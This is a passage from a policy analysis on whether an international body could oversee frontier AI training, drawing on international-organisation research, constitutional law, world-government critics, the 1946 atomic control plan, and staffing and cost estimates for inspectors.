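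The Economic Community of West African States is almost the reverse. It ranks in the top tenth for delegation because its secretariat drafts the budget and has the sole right to propose policy in every field except peacekeeping, and because private individuals can bring cases before its court. But it falls in the bottom third for pooling because member governments have kept their vetoes in every field except peacekeeping. Across the whole sample, the two scores were almost unrelated in 2010, with a correlation of 0.14.

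An independent secretariat that ordered pauses would have far fewer precedents than a council of governments that voted on them. Between 1950 and 2010, the mean score for delegation was 0.24 for proposing decisions and only 0.05 for making them. Governments usually let officials write drafts but kept the final decision for themselves. Hooghe and her colleagues found only two cases in which a secretariat took final decisions. One was the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which decided the budget and some policies between 1952 and 1967.

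International organisations have gained authority slowly. Among the 51 that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. In their earlier study of 72 organisations, Hooghe and Marks found more of both in organisations with many members. Organisations that covered many policy areas had more delegation but less pooling, perhaps because governments fear losing votes on subjects that matter to their own electorates. If that pattern holds for AI, a body with a narrow task is more likely to get majority voting than one that covers everything from copyright to employment. However, the finding is a correlation across existing organisations, none of which supervises a technology that its members regard as the key to military and economic power.

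The researchers measured formal rules, which can differ greatly from practice. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has one of the highest pooling scores because it has abolished the national veto in all six areas, but few ministers worry about its votes. The scores do not reflect how much is at stake in a decision or whether anyone obeys it. They also largely omit monitoring and enforcement, which a separate dataset, *The International Authority Database*, covers. Hooghe and her colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot explain why states grant authority in one case and refuse it in another.

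*International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) treats authority and sovereignty as separate things, so an organisation can exercise authority over a state that is free to leave. Some defenders of Britain's membership of the European Union argued instead that, because Britain could always have left, Parliament had remained sovereign and EU authority was not real. The book's distinction seems right, since a manager can give instructions to an employee who is free to resign, until she does.

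### The objection that strong states decide everything

Realists, who explain world politics through the power of states, would doubt all of this. John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own. On this view, an AI body would order a pause when Washington or Beijing wanted one, and not otherwise. In 1947, Briggs similarly argued that the "collective might" enforcing a world government's laws would turn out to be Russian or American.

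Powerful states have defied international rulings before. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in its harbours. The US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The host in the test case might also be the United States, which would then have far more at stake than it did in 1986.

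But strong states do sometimes give way to international rulings. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization's judges found them illegal in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, saying that they had achieved their purpose. The judges could not force him to comply, but their ruling worked because it made retaliation lawful and so gave other countries a common basis for acting. A realist can rightly answer that Bush gave way mainly because of Europe's economic weight, and that the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so that the appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019. An international ruling can help states use the leverage they already have, but it cannot create that leverage.

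Another reply is that information can change what strong states want. A government may want to continue a training run because it believes that the model is safe or that a rival is about to catch up. A body with good information could change either belief, but this would not sway a government that knew the danger and accepted it.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) that states' sovereignty was already being violated before international organisations began to limit it, contrary to a common assumption. Rulers, he argued, had always proclaimed the principle that outsiders should stay out of a state's domestic affairs, and had broken it whenever it suited them. Sometimes the weaker side agreed to the interference through a treaty or a contract, and sometimes stronger states imposed it. After Greece defaulted on its debts and lost a war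 with the Ottoman Empire, for example, the European powers set up a commission in 1898 to control some of the country's revenues.

Krasner also distinguished several kinds of sovereignty, which a state can have to different degrees. A government may have full legal recognition abroad but be unable to control what happens at home or what crosses its borders. Frontier AI widens this gap between legal recognition and control. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes governments that want sovereign control over AI systems but depend on private companies to build and run them. A French government commission warned in 2024 that France's lag in AI undermined its sovereignty, although no foreign power had taken away any of its legal rights. A country in that position might gain practical control by joining an international body, even if it accepted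 new legal duties.

Krasner's history shows that states have accepted outside interference for centuries, which makes an international AI authority look less revolutionary. But when the interference was coercive, strong states imposed it on weak ones. No coalition of creditors ever took over the customs revenue of the United States, for example. The countries that host the leading AI developers are among the hardest to coerce, so a body with power over them will almost certainly need their consent.

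### Limits in national constitutions

A country's constitution may prevent even a willing government from delegating power to an international body. This problem arose in a US case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, bans most uses of the pesticide but lets member states agree on exemptions for critical uses. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that allowed some production to continue. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the rule permitted more than the members' decisions allowed.

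In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. The judges reasoned that if decisions the members took after ratification were automatically law in the United States, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems. They avoided those problems by treating the decisions as political commitments that US courts could not enforce. The court therefore left open whether Congress could delegate such power, and the case did not concern the separate adjustments by which members tighten the Protocol's limits.

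Two years later the Supreme Court reached a similar result about international judgments. The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the justices agreed that international law required the country to comply, but held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without an act of Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

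An order to pause training could fail in the same way. The United States might have a duty under the treaty to stop the developer, while the developer could lawfully continue under US law. Congress could prevent this by passing a statute, before the treaty took effect, that required a federal agency to carry out any pause order meeting stated conditions. Someone would probably challenge the statute as an unconstitutional transfer of power. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a US official make the final decision, but the official could then refuse, so the host government would regain the discretion that the treaty was meant to remove.

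Germany's constitution is more welcoming, expressly allowing parliament to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by law. But the Federal Constitutional Court set conditions on transfers to the European Union in its judgments on the Maastricht Treaty in 1993 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. It required parliament to grant powers specific enough for voters to know what they have given away, and to keep substantial decisions for itself. It also ruled that the EU must not acquire the power to decide the extent of its own powers, which Briggs had treated as the distinguishing feature of a state. The court reserved the right to check whether EU institutions had exceeded their powers.

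In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its mandate because it had not adequately justified a programme of buying government bonds, and that the EU's Court of Justice had been wrong to approve the programme. The bank supplied further documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The ruling still showed that a national court may insist on the final say over which powers its country has delegated.

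The German conditions concern the EU, which has far wider powers than any AI body would have, but treaty drafters would be sensible to plan for similar conditions. A treaty that let the council move its own danger threshold to any level would be vulnerable to challenge in a German court. A safer text would fix a range, let the council adjust the threshold within it, and refer any change beyond it to national parliaments.

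## Testing the claim that global administration exceeds human capacity

A treaty can give an international body the power to halt a training run, but people then have to use that power competently. Philosophers, economists and theologians have long doubted that anyone can govern the whole world. Some thought it was too large and populous to administer, and others thought a central authority could never know enough. A third group held that government depends on a community the world does not have. After 1945, a group of American experts added that inspectors could not police rival states from outside. Most of these critics were thinking of a government responsible for everything in its territory. An AI body would have one job, so some of their premises may not apply.

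### Distance and numbers

Aristotle argued in *Politics*, around 350 BC, that a state can grow too large to govern well. He thought citizens needed to know one another's characters to choose officials and judge lawsuits well. He also asked who could be herald to so many people without the voice of Stentor, the Greek at Troy who could shout as loudly as fifty men. He set the limit at the largest population that could supply its own needs and that someone could still see all at once.

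Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that the right form of government for a state depends on its size. A republic needed a small territory, he thought, because in a large one people sacrifice the public good to private interests. He thought a monarchy should be of moderate size, since great nobles far from the court may stop obeying a king whose punishments arrive too slowly. A large empire, he argued, needed a despot, whose quick decisions would make up for the distance his orders had to travel and whose distant governors would obey out of fear.

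Jean-Jacques Rousseau was more interested in the cost. In *The People (Continued)*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that the same people pay for separate administrations at the town, district and provincial levels, which leaves little for emergencies. He also argued that one set of laws cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates, and that people feel little affection for rulers they never see. In his account, clerks govern the state because the leaders are too busy to see anything for themselves.

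Immanuel Kant made a similar case against a single world monarchy in 1795. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes his claim that laws "progressively lose their impact as the government increases its range". He expected such a monarchy to become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. But he also argued in *Perpetual Peace* that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations, so he did not reject world government in principle. Because states refuse to do this, he settled for a "negative surrogate", an alliance to prevent war whose members submit to no common laws or compulsion. He thought this alliance would always be in danger of breaking down.

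All four writers assumed that governing requires close knowledge of people and places, and that both this knowledge and the habit of obedience weaken with distance. If they were right, very large governments should be slow, expensive and remote, or else despotic. India fits this prediction poorly. It has more people than the world had when Rousseau was writing, and it has held national elections since 1951. Its administration is often slow, but the country has held together without despotism.

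James Madison had answered the argument in 1787, when opponents of the proposed US constitution were quoting Montesquieu against it. In the tenth of the *Federalist* papers, he argued that size protects a republic, because a large country contains so many interests that no single one can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. In the fourteenth, he argued that a republic can extend as far as its representatives can travel to meet, because its citizens do not have to assemble in one place as they do in a direct democracy. He calculated that the United States measured about 869 miles from north to south and at most 750 from the Atlantic to the Mississippi, making the country not much larger than Germany.

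Madison added that the new government would deal only with a list of subjects common to all the states. He conceded that the plan's opponents would have had some ground for their objection if it had abolished the state governments. So even he thought size was a problem for a central government that did everything, and his answer works better for a body with one task.

Madison was less encouraging in the twentieth *Federalist* paper, which he wrote with Alexander Hamilton. It called "a government over governments" a mistake in theory and a danger in practice. A government can send a constable to arrest a person, but it can coerce a disobedient state only by something close to war. The political scientist Leland Goodrich quoted the passage in *The Amount of World Organization Necessary and Possible* (1946) and concluded that a world authority would be effective to the extent that it bypassed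 states and dealt directly with individuals. An AI body that sent its orders to host governments would be the kind of arrangement Madison and Hamilton distrusted.

Distance would be a minor problem for an international AI authority, because it would supervise only a few developers and the data centres large enough for frontier training. Its inspectors could know the important people by name, much as Aristotle wanted. Rousseau's objection that the same laws cannot suit different climates mostly doesn't apply, because a dangerous model is dangerous everywhere. But Montesquieu was right that speed and restraint conflict. In the test case, most of the month before the order to stop was spent repeating the test and convening governments, and none of the delay was due to distance. The easiest way to save time would be to let one official decide alone, which is a mild version of the despotism Montesquieu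 thought large empires required.

### Knowing enough, and agreeing on what matters

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, wrote *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) against the central planning of economies. In its penultimate chapter, he argued that planning across many countries would be worse than planning within one, because a planner has to decide whose needs come first. Members of a family can usually agree on that, but agreement shrinks as the group grows, and the planner has to rely more on force. Hayek could see no basis for deciding whether a poor Romanian peasant had a more urgent claim than a still poorer Albanian one. He also doubted that a Norwegian fisherman would give up the chance of a better life to help a Portuguese fisherman.

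That chapter is mostly about conflicting values. Hayek made his better-known argument about knowledge a year later, in the essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Much of what matters in an economy is local and temporary, such as an idle machine or a ship about to leave half empty. People on the spot can act on these facts, but a central office would learn of them too late. On these premises, a world planning authority would make poor decisions and then have to impose them on people who disagreed.

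Hayek nevertheless wanted an international authority. He thought it should have a few strictly defined powers, mostly negative, and should above all be able to say "no" to governments whose policies harmed their neighbours. Prohibiting harm requires much less knowledge than planning, because an authority can forbid a factory to poison a river without knowing what the factory should make instead.

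Hayek's distinction helps sort the jobs that governments might give an AI body. A ban on training above a defined danger threshold is a "no". Sharing out scarce computing capacity among countries is planning, because someone must decide whether Kenyan hospitals need it more than Brazilian universities. Approving training runs could be either. An official who checks a developer's plan against a fixed list of precautions is applying a rule, but one who weighs each model's expected benefits against its risks has to rank the claims of millions of people. It would still be wrong to claim Hayek as a supporter of AI pauses, because the policies he wanted to forbid were mainly restrictions on trade, and a pause is itself a restriction.

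He was also hostile to international agencies with exclusive control of one commodity or service, even though they sound modest. He thought a body that controlled all air transport would hold one of the most far-reaching powers imaginable. It could justify almost anything as a technical necessity, and no outsider could check the claim. That warning applies directly to proposals for an international body that would run the world's only frontier AI facility.

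### Government without a community

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that plans for world government got the order of events wrong. In a passage that Providence (2024) reproduces, he wrote that technology had created a potential world community, but people still gave their first loyalty to their families and other intimate communities. In a wartime essay that Providence (2017) republished, he complained that idealists either ignored power or imagined a central pool of it without asking where that power would come from.

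Niebuhr set out the full argument in 1949 in "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that a government has only a limited ability to hold a community together. In his view, people mostly obey laws because the laws match their community's sense of justice. Police can deal with the few who disobey, but they cannot produce the general acceptance that makes policing possible. He doubted that fear of atomic war would unite the world, because peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had united because they feared each other.

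Goodrich's version is easier to apply to an institution. A world government would have to settle conflicts for which no accepted rule existed, so its officials would need a lot of discretion. People accept such decisions only if they share basic values, are used to working together and trust one another. The thirteen American states shared a language and a legal tradition and faced common dangers when they united. Switzerland and Canada united without a common language, but in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union did not even agree on what democracy was. Goodrich feared that a premature attempt at world government would speed up the world's division into two hostile camps.

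If Niebuhr and Goodrich were right, members would obey an authority without a community behind it only where they already agreed or where the strongest members enforced its decisions. The more judgement a single-purpose agency has to exercise, the more this would apply to it. Two hostile states can follow a rule that every large data centre must be registered, because each can see whether the other has complied. They will find it much harder to accept a foreign panel's opinion that a model is too dangerous to finish.

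Institutions can also help to create the trust they need. France and West Germany agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, six years after the war between them ended. Niebuhr could have replied that both countries feared the Soviet Union and had American support. But he did not oppose trying. Sabella, in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, finds hard-won hope at the end of Niebuhr's argument in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944).

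Fear of AI could fit either of Niebuhr's patterns. Governments that fear losing control of AI systems have something like a common enemy, while those that fear a rival's models fear each other. In the test case, the host wants to keep training because it expects a rival to overtake it, so Niebuhr would not have expected the shared danger to unite them.

### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy, and the committee recruited five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The other three were executives from General Electric, the chemical firm Monsanto and a telephone company. The consultants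 visited the secret plants, argued for weeks and unanimously agreed on the plan presented in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants first considered the obvious scheme and concluded that it could not provide security. Under it, countries would run their own atomic plants, promise not to build bombs and admit international inspectors. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so a peaceful programme and a weapons programme look the same through much of their development. Inspectors would therefore have to establish what a government intended to do with its material.

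Inspection would also be an enormous and unpleasant job. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check instruments and accounts, question staff of every rank, and track where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also thought inspectors would fall behind the science and be unable to search intelligently for devices based on principles they had never heard of. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

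The consultants' most original argument was about recruitment. An inspector's job would be to police, audit and look for bad faith, and they thought this work offered a motive "pathetically inadequate" to the task. It might attract the sort of man who had joined the American squads that enforced Prohibition. Airlines, by contrast, had no trouble hiring able young people, because they offered a part in a growing industry.

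The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, build the plants that made bomb material and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Scientists would want to work there, and they would learn from their own research what to look for elsewhere. When the Authority's engineers visited a national reactor to give advice, they would learn more than a police inspector could.

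Ownership also made violations much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to find out where the ore goes, but if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants still expected some hidden activity. They suggested that the Authority take evidence about suspected sites it had no right to enter to an international court, which could ask the government to grant access.

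### Drawing the line between safe and dangerous work

The consultants wanted the Authority to control only dangerous activities, because they thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would repeat many of the irritations of mass inspection. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Countries and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. That included using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually generating power.

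The line depended heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing uranium or plutonium with other material so that it would still work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one such power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They warned that the line would move and said that an agency would deserve confidence only if it could keep re-examining it. Their caution proved justified in 1962, when the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which many people had assumed was useless for bombs.

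The consultants also planned for a country breaking the agreement. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. Its guards could not hold off the host country's army, but a seizure would warn other countries, and the consultants thought the host would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect a war. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, so that it would still be ahead if the plan collapsed during the transition.

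Goodrich doubted that an authority like this could stay limited to atomic energy. He thought effective inspection might require an international force, which the authority would have to raise taxes and recruit people to maintain. He also thought it could not prevent atomic war without dealing with the political quarrels that cause wars. The consultants' plan partly answered his worry about force by relying on warning rather than on the Authority's own army. But the warning was useful only if other countries were prepared to act on it.

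### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the Atomic Development Authority but added swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He was less definite about mines. His proposal placed uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" but allowed the form of control to vary from one deposit to another.

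The consultants had said little about punishment. Acheson thought Baruch's addition was pointless, because only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rule. Baruch thought a treaty without penalties would deceive the public. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the UN, so the veto was its main protection there.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and would work out controls afterwards. At the time only the United States had any to destroy. The Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs, and in July they tested two more at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while the talks continued. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved a report based on Baruch's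 plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union never gave the agreement the plan needed to go further, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The failure was mainly political. The Authority never began work, so nobody learned whether people could have run it. The negotiators disagreed about the veto, whether disarmament or control should come first, and the American monopoly, which Stalin had already ordered his scientists to break. Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of the plan.

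Administrative concerns did affect the politics, however. The consultants asked for international ownership because they thought inspection alone was unmanageable. This made agreement harder for the Soviet government, which would have had to let a foreign organisation survey its territory and run part of its heavy industry. A less intrusive scheme would have been easier to accept, but the consultants believed it would not work.

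Later experience suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection. The IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants for decades, and most countries have kept their commitments. But it missed a large secret programme in Iraq, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the same checks. The consultants were considering how to police rival great powers that all had a strong motive to cheat, and the IAEA's record provides much less evidence about that.

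### Agencies with one job

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the Romanian-born scholar David Mitrany proposed an alternative to the world governments others were designing. He argued that countries should set up a separate international agency for each practical task, with a form suited to that task. Railways might need a continental organisation and aviation a worldwide one. Governments would hand over authority a little at a time, and people would get used to working together without first having to agree on a constitution. This approach, known as functionalism, is a direct answer to Niebuhr because it starts with cooperation, and community may follow.

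Mitrany could point to some old successes. Until 1865, a telegram crossing a European border often had to stop there while one country's clerk wrote it out and handed it to the next country's clerk. Twenty states then formed the International Telegraph Union and agreed on common rules. In 1874, 22 countries founded what became the Universal Postal Union. If every pair of them had needed its own postal treaty, the number of treaties would have been

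22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231

and one agreement did the job instead. It treated the members as a single postal territory, and each country generally kept the money from the stamps it sold, so clerks did not have to divide the postage on every letter. Both organisations survived two world wars and still exist.

These organizations are good evidence against the argument from distance, and they show that hostile governments can cooperate on a narrow task for more than a century. But their rules were easy to enforce. If a country stops delivering foreign letters, other countries will soon stop delivering its own, and it gains little in the meantime, whereas a government that secretly continues a forbidden training run might gain a great deal.

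Sigmund Timberg, who worked in the UN's economic department, wanted agencies that could do more than coordinate. In *The Corporation as a Technique of International Administration* (1952), he observed that a multinational company can open a factory abroad by writing to its local branch, whereas governments that want to act together have to negotiate like rival powers. He proposed that governments jointly charter public corporations, for example to develop the Danube or the Jordan as the Tennessee Valley Authority had developed the Tennessee. Their staff would have authority to carry out the agreed purpose without consulting every foreign ministry at each step.

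Timberg argued that states give up no sovereignty by granting such a charter if they keep control of its terms. The charter should name the group and its purposes, set a time limit and rest on a careful survey. The states should also be able to monitor and supervise the corporation and revoke its charter. But the English East India Company, which appears in his own history of the corporation, is a cautionary example. It began as a chartered group of merchants and ended up ruling India until the middle of the nineteenth century, even though Parliament had the power to end its rule much sooner.

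Timberg tested the idea on the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries had just created. Its executive, the High Authority, could make binding decisions on matters such as mergers and unfair pricing. A court could review those decisions, and an assembly could dismiss the High Authority. In a shortage, however, a council of governments would decide who got the coal and steel. He suspected the founders feared the High Authority would be too close to the industry to treat other users fairly. An AI agency that trained its own frontier models might have the same bias, since its staff would have to judge whether their own work was too dangerous to continue.

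Timberg admitted that the treaty might work differently in practice, and an early crisis showed one of its limits. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, the High Authority asked the council to declare a crisis so that it could impose production quotas. The founders had left that decision to governments, and the governments refused. Their refusal was the obstacle, not a lack of administrative capacity, since the High Authority had the staff, the information and a legal procedure.

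### Applying the arguments to a narrow AI body

The need for knowledge is the hardest of these problems to escape. The 1946 consultants thought a controlling agency had to know as much as the people it controlled, which in frontier AI means the leading developers. They proposed to let the agency do the dangerous work itself. Hayek's warning counts against this, because an agency with a monopoly of that work could answer every criticism by saying that outsiders did not understand it. A compromise would be to give an AI body its own research staff and enough computing capacity to test other people's models, but no exclusive right to train models. It would probably know less than the best developers, but it would not have to judge its own products.

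The consultants' way of recognising violations also partly applies to AI. Frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are the nearest equivalent to uranium. If a treaty required every large cluster to be registered, an unregistered one would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner was using it for. But uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, while companies use AI chips for many ordinary purposes. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the size at which a cluster becomes dangerous will fall. And the consultants could count on a year's warning after a seizure, whereas a thief who copies a finished model can use it almost at once.

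Registration would not help in the test case, because the cluster is legal and the danger comes from what the model can do. Somebody has to judge the test result, and the host government has to accept that judgement from foreigners. The argument about community therefore still applies here, even to a body with a single task.

The treaty could require less judgement if it set a fixed ceiling on computation. With a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the run in the test case would reach the limit on day 49, and reliable records of chip use would be enough to show it. The states would not have to agree about pathogens or trust a panel of scientists. But the ceiling would also forbid every harmless model that exceeded it, and would not stop a dangerous model that stayed below it.

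## Sizing the organisation: staff, money, expertise and speed

Enforcing even a simple ceiling on computation would require people to visit data centres, read the chip records and notice when they don't match. The table shows the size of two organisations that inspect facilities around the world and two that already work on frontier AI. Figures for the last three are approximate.

| Organisation | Staff | Annual money | What it buys |
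|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards department | 870, including 275 inspectors (2022) | €171.4 million for verification (2026) | More than 3,150 field verifications at over 1,380 sites (2024) |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 500, including somewhat more than 100 inspectors | A little over €80 million | About 240 inspections of chemical plants in a normal year, and investigations of suspected attacks |
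| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | Part of the European Commission's budget | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million | Research, and tests of frontier models by agreement with their developers |

The nuclear budget comes from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the staff numbers from the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) and the field work from the IAEA's annual report for 2024. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the number of inspectors at about 800, but that is close to the size of the whole safeguards department, where most staff support the inspectors by analysing samples, maintaining equipment and evaluating information.

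More staff would not solve all of the inspectors' problems. In 2024 the IAEA could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement that severely limits what inspectors can establish. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the agency could draw no conclusion in 2025 about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities, because Iran did not cooperate.

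Neither of the AI organisations sends inspectors to foreign data centres. The EU office can demand information from developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The British institute has no power to stop a model, but its technical staff are probably the closest match to those an international body would need.

### An illustrative inspectorate

Suppose that 60 data centres are large enough for frontier training and that three inspectors visit each of them for five days every month. The work takes

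60 × 12 × 5 × 3 = 10,800 person-days a year

The 60 sites would need about 210 inspectors if each spent as many days in the field as IAEA inspectors do. According to the IAEA Bulletin, about 280 IAEA inspectors worked 14,600 field days in 2021, or 52 each. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain the low figure, because the IAEA's total for 2023 was slightly lower, at 14,302. Inspectors also have to prepare, train and write reports. If each spent 120 days a year in the field, 90 inspectors would be enough.

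A stricter scheme would keep two inspectors at every site day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so the number needed is

60 × 2 × 8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 620

The number of sites matters more than any other assumption. Belfield thought that oversight could focus on the five to ten largest companies, which gives the lowest row in the next table. The figure of 500 comes from Konstantin Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists 500 systems dating from 2019 onwards. Many of the older ones are now too small for frontier work, but the list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.

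One draft treaty would extend the rules to clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalent chips. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them fit in two standard servers. Nobody has a reliable count of clusters that small. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 1 per cent of that capacity were in clusters of that size, there would be about 9,400 of them.

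| What the rule covers | Sites | Inspectors for monthly visits, at 120 field days | The same, at 52 field days | Inspectors for a constant presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main site of each of ten developers | 10 | 15 | 35 | 100 |
| Illustration above | 60 | 90 | 210 | 620 |
| Listed AI supercomputers | 500 | 750 | 1,700 | 5,200 |
| Clusters of 16 chips, if there are 9,400 | 9,400 | 14,100 | 32,500 | 97,000 |

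No government would pay for the option in the bottom row, so a 16-chip rule would have to rely on registration and occasional checks. If two inspectors spent one day a year at each small cluster, the visits would take 18,800 person-days a year, which would require about 360 inspectors at the IAEA's rate. That is feasible, but an owner could misuse the chips for months between visits.

The IAEA's budget gives a rough cost for inspections. Dividing €171.4 million by the number of days inspectors spent in the field in 2023 gives about €12,000 a day, which covers the cameras, laboratories and office staff as well as the inspector. At that rate, visiting 60 sites every month would cost €130 million a year, and visiting 500 would cost €1.1 billion, more than twice the IAEA's regular budget of €442 million. An AI body would need computers to test models instead of laboratories to analyse uranium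 dust. Renting 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million.

These sums are small by the industry's standards. Idle time in the test case costs $14 million a day, and the cost of ten days would fund the 60-site inspectorate for a year.

Testing models takes fewer people than visiting buildings. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and each to do one or two a year. If ten companies did two runs each, and 15 testers spent 30 working days on every model, testing would take 9,000 person-days a year, or 45 people working 200 days each. The British institute already employs more than twice as many technical staff, although they do much besides testing. The harder problem is finding 45 people who can detect what a developer has missed and are available when several companies finish their models in the same month.

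### Using equipment instead of inspectors

Nuclear inspectors can cover so many sites because equipment monitors them between visits. In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. The equivalent for AI would be a continuous record of what large clusters are doing.

Some of these records already exist, because cloud companies log how many chips each customer uses and for how long for billing. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer trying to disguise a training run. Even without deception, a 5 per cent error rate across 500 clusters would mean 25 misclassified clusters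 at every check, and inspectors would not know which ones.

Meters inside the chips would be harder to fool, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A body founded in 2027 could not rely on them before 2032. It would therefore need the most inspectors in its first years, when it would have the least experience of hiring and managing them.

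### Problems that a larger budget would not solve

The IAEA has little trouble attracting applicants. It received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Yet 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant at the end of that period, partly because budget limits had delayed hiring. An AI body could instead have money for posts that few suitable people want.

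Pay is one obstacle to recruiting experts. UN organisations set professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, which in practice has been that of the United States. AI companies often advertise salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, excluding shares. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, and has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some experts will evidently accept less money for work they consider important, particularly if it gives them access to unreleased models. The founders could also put the authority outside the UN pay system. Borrowing staff from the developers would be cheaper, but those staff would be inspecting their past and perhaps future employers.

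The body would also have to recruit from many countries. The IAEA's statute puts competence and integrity first in hiring, but also requires the agency to consider members' financial contributions and geography. Of the IAEA's 180 members, 108 had nationals in regular professional posts in June 2025. Relative to their contributions, the Far East was short by 52 people and North America by 31. Frontier AI expertise is concentrated in the United States and China, so hiring purely on merit would fill the new body with nationals of the two countries it most needs to supervise, but it would have too few people who had trained a large model if it hired mainly by geography.

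Governments also decide who may see their secrets. An international body can check its staff's backgrounds, but it cannot grant an American or Chinese security clearance, and a national clearance can take many months. A state can also reject individual IAEA inspectors. Under the US directive of June 2026, an inspector from Brazil or India would have needed an exemption to use the two restricted models.

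Companies have a similar worry about trade secrets. An inspector who sees how one developer trains its models could be working for a competitor a few years later. The IAEA employs many of its professionals on fixed-term contracts, which brings in recent knowledge but sends people back to the industry. The treaty could require a waiting period before former inspectors join a developer, though this would make the job less attractive. Testing models on the developer's premises would avoid creating another copy for someone to steal. Belfield cited a 2024 assessment that no AI company could yet reliably defend against criminal groups or dishonest insiders, and a new international agency is unlikely to do better at first.

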